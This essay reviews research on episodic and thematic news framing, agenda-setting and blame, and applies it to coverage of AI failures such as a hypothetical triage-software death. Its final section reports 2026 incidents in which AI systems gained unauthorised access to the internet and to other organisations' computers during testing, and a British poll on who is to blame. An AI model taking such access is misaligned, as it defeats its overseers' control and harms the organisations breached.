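There is some evidence from news itself. In an experiment with 395 participants, *Framed for You* (2026) found that an episodic article on how climate change affects Africa led readers to list more thoughts and recall more facts than a thematic one. The advantage in recall depended partly on how the researchers measured it. Contrary to their expectations, the effects did not vary with whether a person prefers episodic or thematic news, perhaps because few participants had a strong preference.

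Aarøe and Petersen add that many people hear news stories from other people. With a professional journalist, they wrote Danish news articles about a proposal to cut welfare benefits. Participants read an article and wrote down what they remembered for another participant, who read that retelling instead of the article and retold it in turn. Each article contained an episodic passage and a thematic passage of about the same length, both arguing for the same side. In the article against the cut, the episodic passage introduced Rikke Hansen, a single mother of three with a back injury and anxiety, who said that after a cut she would be able to think only one meal ahead. The thematic passage reported that 26 percent of recipients were outright poor.

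In a supplementary experiment, each of 403 people read only one kind of passage. Among those who read an argument against the cut, people given the episodic version correctly reproduced about 19 percent of its content, while people given the thematic version reproduced about 6 percent. The episodic group also wrote more, about 42 words compared with 28.

Reading the episodic version directly did not change opinions any more than reading the thematic one (d = 0.14 for the articles in favour of the cut and -0.03 for those against). In a further test, Aarøe and Petersen could rule out a difference of 0.3 or more, but not one as small as 0.1.

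The results were different when people got the story second or third hand. Among people who received retellings of the article against the cut, those who got more of its episodic content supported the cut less. The difference between the least and the most episodic content was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large. The amount of thematic content had no detectable effect. These findings are correlational because nobody assigned the retellers to include more or less of the article. Aarøe and Petersen adjusted for the education, ideology and other traits of both the writer and the reader, but people who wrote fuller retellings may also have been more persuasive in other ways.

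A single case may therefore have little advantage over percentages among the article's readers, but it gains one when they describe the article to friends and leave the percentages out.

### Which victim, and what remedy

Ostfeld and Mutz suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they used different victims. They asked 742 white, non-Latino American adults to read a news story about immigrants who feared deportation under a proposed law. In some versions the immigrants were "the Lina family" and in others an unnamed group. The photograph showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned people. The immigrants either ate onion rings and buffalo wings at Roy's Diner while discussing local events, or ate spicy goat meat at an ethnic food market while speaking their native language and discussing events in their native country.

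Naming the family led to more welcoming views on immigration when its members resembled the reader than when they did not. This result is borderline. It is not significant on the usual two-sided test (F = 3.41), but it is after controlling for party and education. Readers also blamed the immigrants less when the story named a family, whether or not the family resembled them. This is hard to reconcile with Iyengar's theory, because naming a family makes a story about as individual as it can be. Ostfeld and Mutz acknowledge that readers might place more blame on a victim even less like them.

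It is hard to predict which victims will win sympathy. Socia varied the race, sex and age of the pedestrian and expected a white girl to draw the most support, in line with older research on the "ideal victim", but only laws named after a Black woman, a Black girl or a Black boy did significantly better than the unnamed law. The probability of strong support was lowest for a law named after a white woman, 23 points below the same law named after a Black woman. The survey ran in August 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, which Socia thinks may explain the result. In Sheppard (2022), right-leaning participants rated a conservative law lower when its title named a victim, while left-leaning participants were unaffected.

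It also matters whether the audience can blame the person. Aarøe and Petersen's article in favour of the benefit cut featured Jesper Jørgensen, aged 31, who had lived on benefits for 11 years, played war games online most of the day and said he would probably find a job if benefits were lower. He is as vivid as Rikke Hansen, and a reader who takes him as typical will want the government to spend less. But the woman in Gross's column had broken the law, and readers who pitied her still wanted softer sentences. Ostfeld and Mutz cite similar results for exemplars who were convicted criminals. They also report that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an abstract group of wrongdoers, so a story that names a culprit as well as a victim may lead readers to focus on punishing the culprit.

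A proposed remedy may be the most important condition, although none of these experiments varies it by itself. Rosemary's readers had a bill before them and needed only to approve it. Gross's column argued against a specific policy. *There's More to the Story* (Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett, 2020) found that policy narratives about one person, like those about a group, can increase support for action by the community. Springer and Harwood's retired men asked for an end to Social Security, and their readers moved that way. A crime report on the evening news usually proposes no policy, so viewers who feel for the victim have to think of one themselves.

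### Ellen Marsh a week later

On this view, Ellen Marsh is close to an ideal exemplar. She is named, many readers could imagine her as their own mother, and the worst she did was wait. Her daughter's remark that she "didn't want to make a fuss" might hint that she was to blame, but it should make readers angrier on her behalf, especially because it is a direct quotation. Readers should see her as one of many patients at risk and want the government to step in.

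The one weakness of Marsh's story is that it includes no policy proposal. Adding a sentence in which her daughter calls for a law to test such programs should increase support for testing more than any further detail about Marsh's death. Naming the nurse should reduce that support, because it gives readers someone to punish.

The choice of patient could reverse the effect. If the dead patient had been a drunk 30-year-old who swore at the nurse, the story would be just as episodic, but many readers might decide that the software's decision was justified.

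Readers of the thematic story may well support testing more than Marsh's readers do immediately after reading. A week later, few of them are likely to remember the forty hospitals or the 23 cases, while Marsh's readers should still remember the woman with her daughter's coat round her shoulders and may have told their friends about her. If researchers asked both groups again then and the thematic readers still supported testing more, this view would be hard to defend.

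## The view that the amount of coverage matters more than its frame

Some researchers doubt that a story's frame has much effect on readers, whereas both earlier views assume that the way a reporter tells the Westmere story changes what readers think about it. On this third view, people come to care about an issue because it keeps appearing in the news, and what they think about it depends mostly on what they already believed. The number of stories reporters wrote about AI failures would matter more than whether they presented each failure as a single case or as part of a trend.

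### Counting the news in Chapel Hill

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign and published the result in 1972. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what the politicians were saying. They then compared the answers with the emphasis the news media serving the town gave each issue. The correlation was about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

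That number is less impressive than it looks because it comes from comparing only five main issues in one town at one time. It also can't show whether the coverage or the voters' concern came first. Voters may have worried about the Vietnam War because the news was full of it, or both voters and editors may have been responding to the war.

*Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review, describes a later study that compared which pairs of issues were prominent together in American news and in Gallup polls from 2007 to 2011. The yearly correlations between news and public opinion ran from 0.65 to 0.87. The researchers also made nine comparisons of whether news predicted later opinion better than opinion predicted later news. News was the better predictor in six and opinion in two, while in one the prediction went both ways. But a recession would make the economy more prominent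 in both the news and the polls, possibly with a short delay in the polls, so real events could still explain much of the match.

In Sweden, Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck found that issues with more coverage in traditional news media tended to become more important to the public over time. They found no such effect for issues that got little coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish reporting on AI, concludes from this that the number of AI articles is important. If coverage has to reach a threshold before it affects the public, a few stories about triage software might not change public concern, whatever their frame.

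### Altered newscasts

An experiment can rule out the effect of real events because all its participants live through the same ones. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) ran two such experiments in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported them in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. Iyengar later argued that episodic stories turn blame towards individuals.

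Residents who answered a newspaper advertisement received $20 to come to converted offices at Yale University on six consecutive days. On the first day they filled in a questionnaire. On each of the next four they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had replaced some stories in the middle of the recording with old ones from a television archive, so that one group, for example, saw a steady run of stories about weaknesses in American defence. On the sixth day, 24 hours after the last broadcast, everyone answered the questions again.

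The researchers measured the importance of each problem by asking people how important it was, how much they cared about it, how often they talked about it, and whether the federal government should do more about it even if taxes rose. The four answers added up to a score between 4 and 20. The table shows how far the second score was above or below what a person's first score predicted.

| Problem in the added stories | Viewers | Stories | Change among these viewers | Change among other viewers |
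|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence (November 1980) | 13 | 4 | +0.90 | -0.79 |
| Defence (February 1981) | 15 | 5 | +0.76 | -0.44 and -0.34 |
| Pollution (February 1981) | 14 | 5 | +1.53 | -0.71 and -0.23 |
| Inflation (February 1981) | 15 | 8 | +0.11 | -0.11 and -0.06 |

In 1980, viewers of the defence stories ranked defence sixth of eight national problems at the start and second at the end. Pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw the pollution stories. The eight inflation stories had no effect, probably because viewers had already given inflation an average score of 18.5 out of 20.

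About fifteen minutes of television over four days is little exposure for changes of this size. But the samples are tiny, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to a version of the news. People in a session sometimes chatted during the broadcast, so the number of independent observations is even smaller. The finding is more believable because it held twice for defence and then for pollution.

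The number of stories viewers could remember made no detectable difference to how important they thought the problem was. Viewers who knew more about politics tended to raise more objections to the stories, and those who raised more objections changed their minds less (a correlation of -0.40). One viewer of the pollution stories, for example, remarked that the reporter had admitted to having no evidence of a link with lung disease. Few people know enough about hospital triage software to object in this way, so coverage of it should have a strong effect on how important they think it is.

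### From importance to opinion

Agenda-setting research addresses a narrower question than Iyengar's later work on blame, because people can think an issue is important without having a view on who is at fault. The 1982 score makes this distinction less clear, since one of its four questions was about federal action, and Iyengar and colleagues did not report that question separately.

They did find one link between importance and political judgment, which they called priming. After watching stories about a problem, people gave that problem more weight when they judged the president. In the second experiment, ratings of how Jimmy Carter had handled defence correlated at 0.88 with ratings of his overall performance among viewers of the defence stories, against 0.53 among the others. The correlations were also higher among viewers of the pollution stories (0.63 against 0.42) and the inflation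 stories (0.63 against 0.39), even though the inflation viewers had not come to think inflation more important. Results for Carter's competence were less consistent, and in the first experiment they went in the opposite direction.

If priming works for AI, a month of reports on failed triage software would lead voters to judge a health minister more by the minister's record on software, even if each report covered a single patient. But further experiments by Iyengar, Kinder and Peters found that priming was stronger when the news portrayed the president as responsible for the problem. How the news assigns responsibility is part of its frame, so even in priming research the effect doesn't depend only on the amount of coverage.

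### What meta-analyses say about frames

The other half of this view is that frames have little effect. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis that combined 138 experiments on political framing, only partly supports this. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, and negligible effects on behaviour. A medium effect is, by a common convention, around half a standard deviation. The gaps between episodic and thematic versions in the earlier pension and animal welfare experiments were about that size or a little smaller.

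That effect of framing in experiments is about as large as most effects that communication researchers study. *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized*, which draws on 149 meta-analyses, reports an average correlation of 0.21, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.43 standard deviations between two equal groups. Three-quarters of the meta-analyses found correlations below 0.29. An effect of this size is hard to reconcile with the claim that frames do nothing.

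Amsalem and Zoizner found only small framing effects in studies where people met competing frames, as they might in everyday life. In a typical experiment, a participant reads one article and answers questions about it straight away. At home, the same person might read about Ellen Marsh at breakfast, hear a hospital manager defend the software on the radio, and see a chart of triage errors in the evening.

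Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this kind of competition in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using adults and students and two issues, the management of urban growth and the right of an extremist group to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of frames without removing it. The effect of a frame also depended more on its quality than on how often people encountered it, and repetition did not make up for a weak argument. This is evidence against the view that only quantity matters. It is compatible with the New Haven results if repetition makes people care about a subject without making a poor argument about it convincing. In that case, volume and framing have different effects, and it makes little sense to ask which matters more in general.

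A better argument for the quantity view is how long the effects last. The New Haven researchers could confirm effects for only 24 hours, but they thought this was enough because a new newscast renews the effect every evening. A thematic article's effect is not renewed unless other reporters adopt the same frame. Coppock found persuasive effects that lasted ten days, but in the memory experiments most of a statistic's influence vanished overnight, which suggests that the effect of a single trend story will fade quickly.

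Effects as large as those in the 1982 experiments may also be harder to find now. *Is Time of the Essence* (2026) analysed research on seven theories of media effects, with a total of 525,670 participants, and found that reported effects have shrunk over time while becoming more statistically significant. It points to changes in research methods and media technology. Small early studies tend to exaggerate effects, and people now choose from far more sources than three television networks. Either reason should lower our expectations for both agenda-setting and framing.

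### Six years of crisis news in the Netherlands

Few framing studies follow people through real news over a long period. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, did so for the economic crisis of 2009 to 2015. Boukes coded a large body of Dutch crisis news for episodic and thematic framing, then linked it to a panel survey, which repeatedly questioned the same 3,270 people. The survey asked how responsible individual citizens and politicians each were for causing the crisis.

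People who had seen more episodic crisis news came to hold individual citizens less responsible, while thematic news made no difference to that judgment. Episodic news also lowered the blame people put on politicians, and thematic news raised it, but both effects occurred mainly among people with right-wing views on the economy.

| | First view: cases turn blame towards individuals | Second view: cases build support for government action | Dutch panel |
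|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic news and blame for citizens | Rises | Falls | Fell |
| Episodic news and blame for politicians | Falls | Rises | Fell, mainly on the right |
| Thematic news and blame for politicians | Rises | No clear prediction | Rose, mainly on the right |

Each of the earlier views gets one of its main predictions wrong. Iyengar's theory correctly predicts less blame for politicians, at least on the right, but it also predicts that the blame will shift to individuals, and here individuals were blamed less too. The second view correctly predicts that stories about particular people make audiences kinder to them. It also predicts that audiences will blame the government instead, as viewers did in Boukes's 2015 television experiment, but the panel shows no sign of that.

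The blame for the financial crisis may well have shifted to banks and the world economy, but a question about citizens and politicians can't confirm that. The same gap exists for AI. If a story about Marsh makes readers blame both the patient and the health ministry less, they may blame the company that sold Sortwell more, and neither of the earlier views deals much with companies.

Boukes suggests ideology as one reason earlier studies disagreed about the direction of framing effects. If an effect exists mainly on the right, an experiment on left-leaning students could miss an effect that a sample with a different political mix could find. It is less clear why the right would be more responsive. Perhaps left-wing people already held politicians and the economic system responsible, so they learned nothing new from thematic news, just as New Haven viewers learned nothing new from eight stories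 about inflation.

Like most studies outside the laboratory, the panel did not assign people their news, so researchers have to infer what each respondent saw from the outlets they use. Following the same people over time removes many of the stable differences between them, such as those between tabloid and financial paper readers, but someone who became angrier with the government might also have changed newspapers.

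The panel supports this third view's claim that existing beliefs decide how people take the news. But in the panel, frames also affected blame over years of ordinary coverage, which a strict version of the view would rule out.

### When many cases look like a trend

Suppose no newspaper writes the thematic Westmere story. Instead, over six weeks, readers see a report about Marsh, then one about a boy whom another hospital's software sent home with meningitis, then four more like them. None of the reports mentions the others. Many readers would probably still infer the pattern a thematic story would have described, that triage software often goes wrong.

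This is a hypothesis, but a plausible one. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory* attributes agenda-setting to the combined weight of many different messages about one issue, which need not share a frame.

The New Haven pollution stories come close to a test of this view. Four of the five each covered one place: toxic waste in Memphis, asbestos in the soil of one area, leukaemia among children in a Massachusetts town where companies had dumped chemicals, and an underground coal fire sending carbon monoxide into Pennsylvania homes. Viewers came to see pollution as a bigger national problem. But the fifth story was a feature on waste sites across the nation, and it may have caused most of that change. It ran for more than five minutes, over a third of the total, and viewers saw it the day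 before they answered the final questions.

Even if readers do add cases up, they would get only part of what a thematic story provides. From six reports they might infer that failures are common, but they wouldn't learn why, or that no regulator tests the programs. Iyengar complained that after decades of nightly crime reports, viewers still blamed the criminals. A run of cases might therefore raise people's sense of risk without changing whom they blame.

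The amount of coverage can also misrepresent the risk. After a shocking death, editors look for similar cases, so six reports in six weeks may reflect their interest more than any change in hospitals.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They could send people one, three or six single-case reports over two weeks, and send another group one thematic article that covers the same six cases in a sentence. They could then ask everyone how often such software fails and who should deal with the failures. If the hypothesis is right, people who read six reports should estimate about the same failure rate as people who read the thematic article. The second question would show whether the two groups also agree on who should deal with the failures.

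### Westmere for a day or for a fortnight

On this view, the two Westmere stories should have similar effects if each appears once. A survey taken immediately afterward might find a medium-sized gap in attitudes between the two groups of readers, in either direction, but the gap should shrink once they heard the hospital's side and read other news. Neither story alone should do much to make people rank AI among the nation's main problems.

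Repetition should matter far more than the frame. If the episodic version led every bulletin for a fortnight while the thematic one ran on an inside page, public concern should rise because of Marsh, although her story contains no figures. If the two versions swapped places, concern should rise because of the forty hospitals. People who already thought AI a grave problem could not become much more concerned in either case. Those who knew a lot about medical software would be the hardest to affect, because they could argue against what they saw and read.

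Blame should depend on the reader's politics. If the Dutch pattern carries over to triage software, right-leaning readers would hold the authorities more responsible after the thematic story than after Marsh's, while left-leaning readers would judge them about the same after either. The pattern may not carry over, since the Dutch question was about an economic crisis and AI may divide people along other lines.

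The hardest test of this view would compare two similar regions whose newspapers ran the same number of stories about triage failures. Newspapers in one region would cover the failures only as individual cases, and those in the other only as a trend. If, after two months, many more people in the second region wanted the government to test the software, the amount of coverage could not be the main influence on support for regulation, however much it affected concern.

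## Does the press report AI failures as isolated cases?

The three views disagree about how episodic stories affect readers, and the disagreement matters more if most of the stories readers see are episodic. American news coverage of road deaths is almost entirely episodic. Coverage of AI failures might be too, but there is little evidence. Only one content analysis, by Chuan and colleagues (2019), seems to have sorted AI news into episodic and thematic stories. It found that 61.2 percent of articles were episodic, but this is weaker evidence about coverage of failures than it appears.

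### The 2019 count

Chuan and colleagues searched two databases for articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" published between January 2009 and mid-September 2018 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Post*. They report finding 2,485 articles, although their counts for the five papers add up to 2,211. *The New York Times* supplied 1,475 and the *New York Post* only 14. They then drew a random sample of 399, in proportion to the number of articles from each paper and year. The sample therefore represents *The New York Times* more than the American press. About five-sixths of it dates from 2016 or later.

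Three graduate students coded each article as a whole. They classified specific examples, case studies and reports on events as episodic, and general discussions, such as how AI is changing various industries, as thematic.

| Label | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | 244 | 61.2% |
| Thematic | 107 | 26.8% |
| Mixed | 48 | 12.0% |

With 399 articles, sampling error could move the episodic share by about five points either way. Coding errors add more uncertainty. The coders' average agreement of 0.8 comes from a test on 40 articles, and Chuan and colleagues give no separate figure for this variable. They used Perreault and Leigh's formula, which assumes that coders who guess pick each label equally often. If agreement on this variable was exactly average, two coders gave the same label to 76 percent of articles and disagreed on about ten of the 40. Coders often match by chance when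 most articles are episodic, and a stricter measure that corrects for this would put agreement at about 0.55, well below the 0.8 that content analysts usually want.

Errors on that scale probably wouldn't change which type was more common, since episodic articles outnumbered thematic ones by more than two to one. The figure is usable as a baseline for how large American newspapers covered AI in general in the 2010s.

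### Launches, deals and threats

The 61 percent figure covers all AI news, much of which has nothing to do with failure. Chuan and colleagues' example of an episodic article is a report on a press conference for an AI product. The largest group, 143 articles mainly about business and the economy, leaned episodic. The 34 articles mainly about threats from AI and the 49 about politics and policy leaned thematic. Product launches and company deals probably make up a large part of the 61 percent.

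The coders also recorded whether each article mentioned a risk, and 190 did. Chuan and colleagues don't report how many of the 190 were episodic. From their totals, the number could be anywhere from 35 (18 percent), if all 209 articles without a risk were episodic, to all 190. An article could also mention a risk without reporting a failure, for example by predicting job losses.

An article can also count as thematic without explaining how often AI systems fail or why. Most of the articles that raised ethical concerns did so in general terms, in the title, the introduction or the last paragraph, without discussing any issue in depth. A coder could fairly call such an article thematic.

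The sample ends four years before ChatGPT launched. Between 2016 and 2018, the share of articles that touched on politics or policy rose from 22.4 to 37.3 percent, and the share that touched on ethics rose from 8.1 to 26.8 percent between 2017 and 2018. If policy stories still tend to be thematic, the thematic share may have grown since then. But AI companies now launch far more products, which would lower it.

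### What later studies measured

Later researchers seem to have dropped the distinction between episodic and thematic framing. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* cites the distinction but sorts stories by how they conceptualise a technology, present it as new, describe using it and evaluate it. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a thesis on 300 articles from three American newspapers, found eight frames that are really subjects, including misuse and misinformation, work and automation, and whether the AI boom is a bubble. A reporter could cover any of these through one case or through a trend, so the results can't be used to work out how much coverage is episodic or thematic. They do show how much of AI news is about failure.

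Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used software to analyze 293,729 articles that mainstream outlets around the world published between January 2022 and July 2025. Positive articles were the most common throughout, and fewer than 30 percent were negative. The researchers also list the main clusters of stories for the months with the most coverage. None of the 57 entries from January 2023 to October 2024 is about an AI system harming a particular person. The closest are about Samsung and Apple banning staff from using tools like ChatGPT for fear of data leaks, and the World Health Organization warning about generative AI in health care. AI failures were thus rarely the biggest AI news, although the list omits smaller stories, and the search terms were for generative AI and language models, so they would mostly miss stories such as driverless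 car crashes.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found a similar pattern using coders who read the articles themselves. It analysed 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The most common frame was progress, with 35.5 percent of the total, mostly in the sense of AI helping with everyday problems. Scientific and technical uncertainty, which includes the flaws and limits of AI, came second with 16 percent.

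Three leading American newspapers were more critical. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. More than half mentioned shortcomings of AI, a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and only five articles mentioned mass job losses. Ninety percent focused on the present, which makes the coverage concrete but not necessarily episodic, because an article about the present can still make a general claim, such as "today's systems are unreliable."

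The tone of AI coverage may have become more negative after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that language about danger and risk then took up a larger share of the coverage. Readers also saw such language more often because there was much more AI news.

*The Many Morals of AI*, the October 2026 comparison of regions, suggests that negative AI news partly reflects the habits of the press. It compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, all in English and published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33 percent of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere, but 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects were negative too. North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely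 to carry a cautionary message, though that gap fell to 5.0 points after adjusting for tone. Two language models labelled the articles, and their rankings of the most common keywords matched only moderately.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to find 12,385 online articles from six countries that reported a negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. The model also sorted the effects into seven categories. In American outlets, 37.3 percent of these articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31.1 percent covered deliberate misuse. Another category, failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20.0 percent and also includes fears that a future AI could wipe out humanity. AI failures are therefore a minority subject even in negative coverage of AI. The researchers could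 download only articles that were free to read, so their sample probably misses much of the elite press that dominates the other studies' samples.

None of the samples described so far runs past July 2025, so they can't show how reporters handled the incidents of 2026.

### Responsibility in print

Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, come closest to addressing Iyengar's concern with blame. They coded whom *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* held responsible for creating and for solving the ethical problems of generative AI, which roughly matches the distinction between causal and treatment responsibility. The newspapers placed responsibility at the societal level more often than at the individual level.

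This doesn't necessarily make the coverage thematic. A reporter can describe one chatbot's dangerous advice and quote an expert who says regulators should have acted. That story is episodic, even though the expert holds society responsible. Iyengar's claim is also about the conclusions audiences draw, and they can blame the chatbot's user whatever the expert says. Both newspapers have well-informed readers, and local television may well report AI failures differently.

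News about a disease outbreak shows the same pattern. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, Ahmed (2026) studied headlines about the 2026 measles outbreak in Bangladesh from seven English-language newspapers. Only about 9 percent assigned blame, and 32 of those 37 headlines blamed a system failure, such as a lapsed vaccination campaign, rather than a named person. But an outbreak with 97,000 suspected cases is by nature a trend, whereas many AI incidents have a single victim.

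Placing AI in a wider context doesn't always encourage readers to demand change. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. They found that journalists presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies. Readers who think AI is inevitable could see repeated failures as a necessary part of progress.

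### Why reporters wait for something to happen

An event gives a reporter a date, a place and people to quote. A reporter can write up one death on a ward in an afternoon, but reporting a trend takes comparable figures from many wards, which hospitals may not keep. Editors also value novelty. The first patient misjudged by triage software is news, but the twenty-fourth may not be unless the total becomes the story.

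Sources matter as much as deadlines, and AI reporters depend on companies much as crash reporters depend on the police. Of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 155 cited someone from a company or business, 35 cited a politician or government official, and eight cited an activist. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, compared with 12 percent of those that cited nobody with a stake.

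Companies also create news events. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but according to the Columbia Journalism Review, online news coverage only picked up in January and February, around when BuzzFeed, Microsoft and Google made announcements about chatbots. Companies rarely announce failures, which usually reach newsrooms as single cases because someone sues, the police arrest the wrong person or a patient dies. After a crash, for example, German newspapers wrote more about driverless cars, and in a more negative tone.

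Zai and colleagues call the AI debate "event-driven" because no election or parliamentary debate sets its timetable, which leaves journalists more say over what to cover. They can respond to a crash with a trend story as easily as with a report on the crash itself.

Reporters are most likely to cover the trend rather than a single case when they have time and records. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with exposing COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and with shedding light on the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Neither story would have meant much as a single case, because one high risk score doesn't reveal a bias. A hearing or a bill also helps, because it gives reporters a reason to write about the whole problem on a particular day.

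Reporters can add context more easily by citing a running total of AI incidents, which they can now take from a public archive. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that such archives depend on what gets reported, cover countries unevenly and attribute causes inconsistently. The archives draw mostly on the news, so their totals can also rise just because journalists have become more interested in AI.

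### Three real stories under the 2019 rule

The examples below show where coders would disagree when applying Chuan and colleagues' rule to real failures. The first two are among those that Allaham and colleagues found in left-leaning American outlets. The third is a 2021 article in *The New York Times* that Vicsek and colleagues quote. The table considers only the core of each story, whereas a coder would also need to weigh how much space the reporter gave to each part.

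| Story | Reason to code it episodic | Reason to code it thematic |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest Porcha Woodruff, who is eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software wrongly flags her as a carjacking suspect | One arrest and one named person | The reporter may mention other false matches |
| Mortgage approval software discriminates against applicants of colour | If the news is the release of an analysis, the story reports an event | The harm is a pattern across many applicants |
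| IBM's Watson fails to live up to the company's grand visions | A case study of one product | The reporter uses Watson to make a point about AI in general |

Most coders would call the Woodruff story episodic, and one sentence about other wrongful arrests probably wouldn't change their minds. Under a looser rule, that sentence would make the story thematic. BikePGH's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions Media Tip Sheet* (2023), which a cycling and walking group adapted from the research on crash reports, gives "This is the tenth fatal collision this year" as an example of thematic framing. The choice of rule can change the totals substantially. For example, the thematic share of Ralph and colleagues' crash reports rises from 6 to 16 percent if any thematic element is enough.

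Even the mortgage story, which seems the most clearly thematic, could be coded as episodic, because the definition of episodic includes the phrase "event-oriented report." Newspapers often learn of a pattern because somebody publishes a study of it. One coder might treat the publication as the event and another might focus on the pattern, and the rule allows both.

The Watson story is the hardest to label. Under the rule, case studies are episodic, and the article is about one product from one company. But the reporter calls Watson "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris around A.I.", which presents the product as an example of a broader problem. A coder could defend any of the three labels. The story also reports no accident or victim, so an archive of incidents would probably leave it out, although most readers would call it a story about AI failing.

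Disagreement like this is normal. Ahmed's two coders sorted measles headlines into four kinds, including threat, blame and reassurance, and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They disagreed partly over what counted as blame, since a headline about a vaccine shortage need not imply that anyone is at fault. A third analyst settled all 67 disagreements using fixed rules.

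Coding articles with software introduces other problems. Zai and colleagues coded the same articles by hand and with topic-modelling software. The software identified political actors as the most frequent speakers, with 32.8 percent of voices, compared with 3.2 percent in the human coding, because it counted politicians an article mentioned even when they were not the ones framing AI. It also found mostly negative positions in stories about progress, where the human coders found mostly positive ones.

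Language models read context better, but *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) found that human coders consistently outperformed them at identifying frames. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. In Ahmed's study, a language model agreed closely with the final labels (a kappa of 0.89), far more than the two human coders agreed with each other. But an analyst had assigned those labels using the same written rules as the model. A model that applies a rule correctly can still produce a misleading count if the rule treats every product launch as an episode.

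### A study that would settle it

The sample should start from failures, which researchers could draw at random from an incident archive. They could then search a general news database for every report on each one, including reports the archive missed. This sample alone would be biased, because an incident archive leaves out trend stories that name no particular event. The researchers would need a second sample from a search of the same outlets for articles about AI errors, harms or complaints, whether or not they mention an incident. Both samples should include local papers and television and run to the end of 2026.

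The number of incidents a study covers matters more than the number of articles. To estimate the share of articles that report an AI failure as an isolated case to within three percentage points, researchers would need about 1,070 unrelated articles. But reports on the same incident resemble one another and often copy the same agency story. If each incident has five reports and the correlation between reports on the same incident is 0.2, researchers would need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many articles, or about 1,900 from roughly 385 incidents.

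*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, offers a good model for the codebook. Its coders must support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the material, use no outside knowledge, and record only what reportedly happened, not what could happen. They enter "unknown" when no quotation supports a value. They judge all the material on an incident together, but a framing study should code each article separately so that differences between articles remain visible.

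Researchers should also answer narrower questions about each article instead of choosing between three broad labels. Does the article mention another case of the same kind? Does it say how many cases there have been, and out of how many uses of the system? Does it give a cause beyond the people involved, such as a lack of testing? Does it name a victim? Does anyone in it propose a change in policy? Researchers could then apply both the strict rule and the looser one to the same answers and report both totals. They should also report agreement on each question separately, using a measure that corrects for chance.

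The Woodruff story would still count as a report about one woman, but the data would also show whether it mentioned other cases. The coders could apply the same questions to reports on failures of cars and ordinary medical devices in the same outlets. If those reports mention earlier cases just as rarely, the tendency to report AI failures in isolation comes from the way newsrooms work and has little to do with AI.

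## Whom do people blame when an AI system causes harm?

Iyengar divides blame between private individuals and society or government. An AI incident adds the developer, the deployer, the user and the system itself, so blaming an individual no longer points to one kind of remedy. A reader who blames the nurse may want the hospital to discipline or retrain the nurse. Sortwell's maker is also a private party, so blaming it counts as individual blame in Iyengar's scheme, but people usually control companies through courts and regulators. A reader who blames the maker could therefore want government action as much as a reader who blames the health ministry.

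### Britons blame the company and want rules

In 2026, news organisations reported that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing. The polling company YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility for such incidents and what rules might prevent them.

| Most responsible | Share | Supported remedy | Share |
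|---|---|---|---|
| Company that built and deployed the system | 56% | Legal liability for companies | 64% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% | Stricter government regulation of testing | 61% |
| Government or regulators | 8% | Independent audits before deployment | 42% |
| Company whose systems were breached | 7% | Industry self-regulation | 24% |
| Don't know | 14% | | |

Age made little difference to whether people blamed the company, but over-65s were more likely than younger people to blame the researchers or engineers (21 percent, compared with 10 to 14 percent).

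Although about 77 percent placed most of the responsibility on private parties, 61 percent wanted stricter regulation. Iyengar's theory would predict little demand for government action when so many people hold private parties responsible. Only 8 percent held the government most responsible, so at least 53 percent wanted stricter regulation without giving that answer. These answers are consistent if people assign causal responsibility to the company and treatment responsibility to the government.

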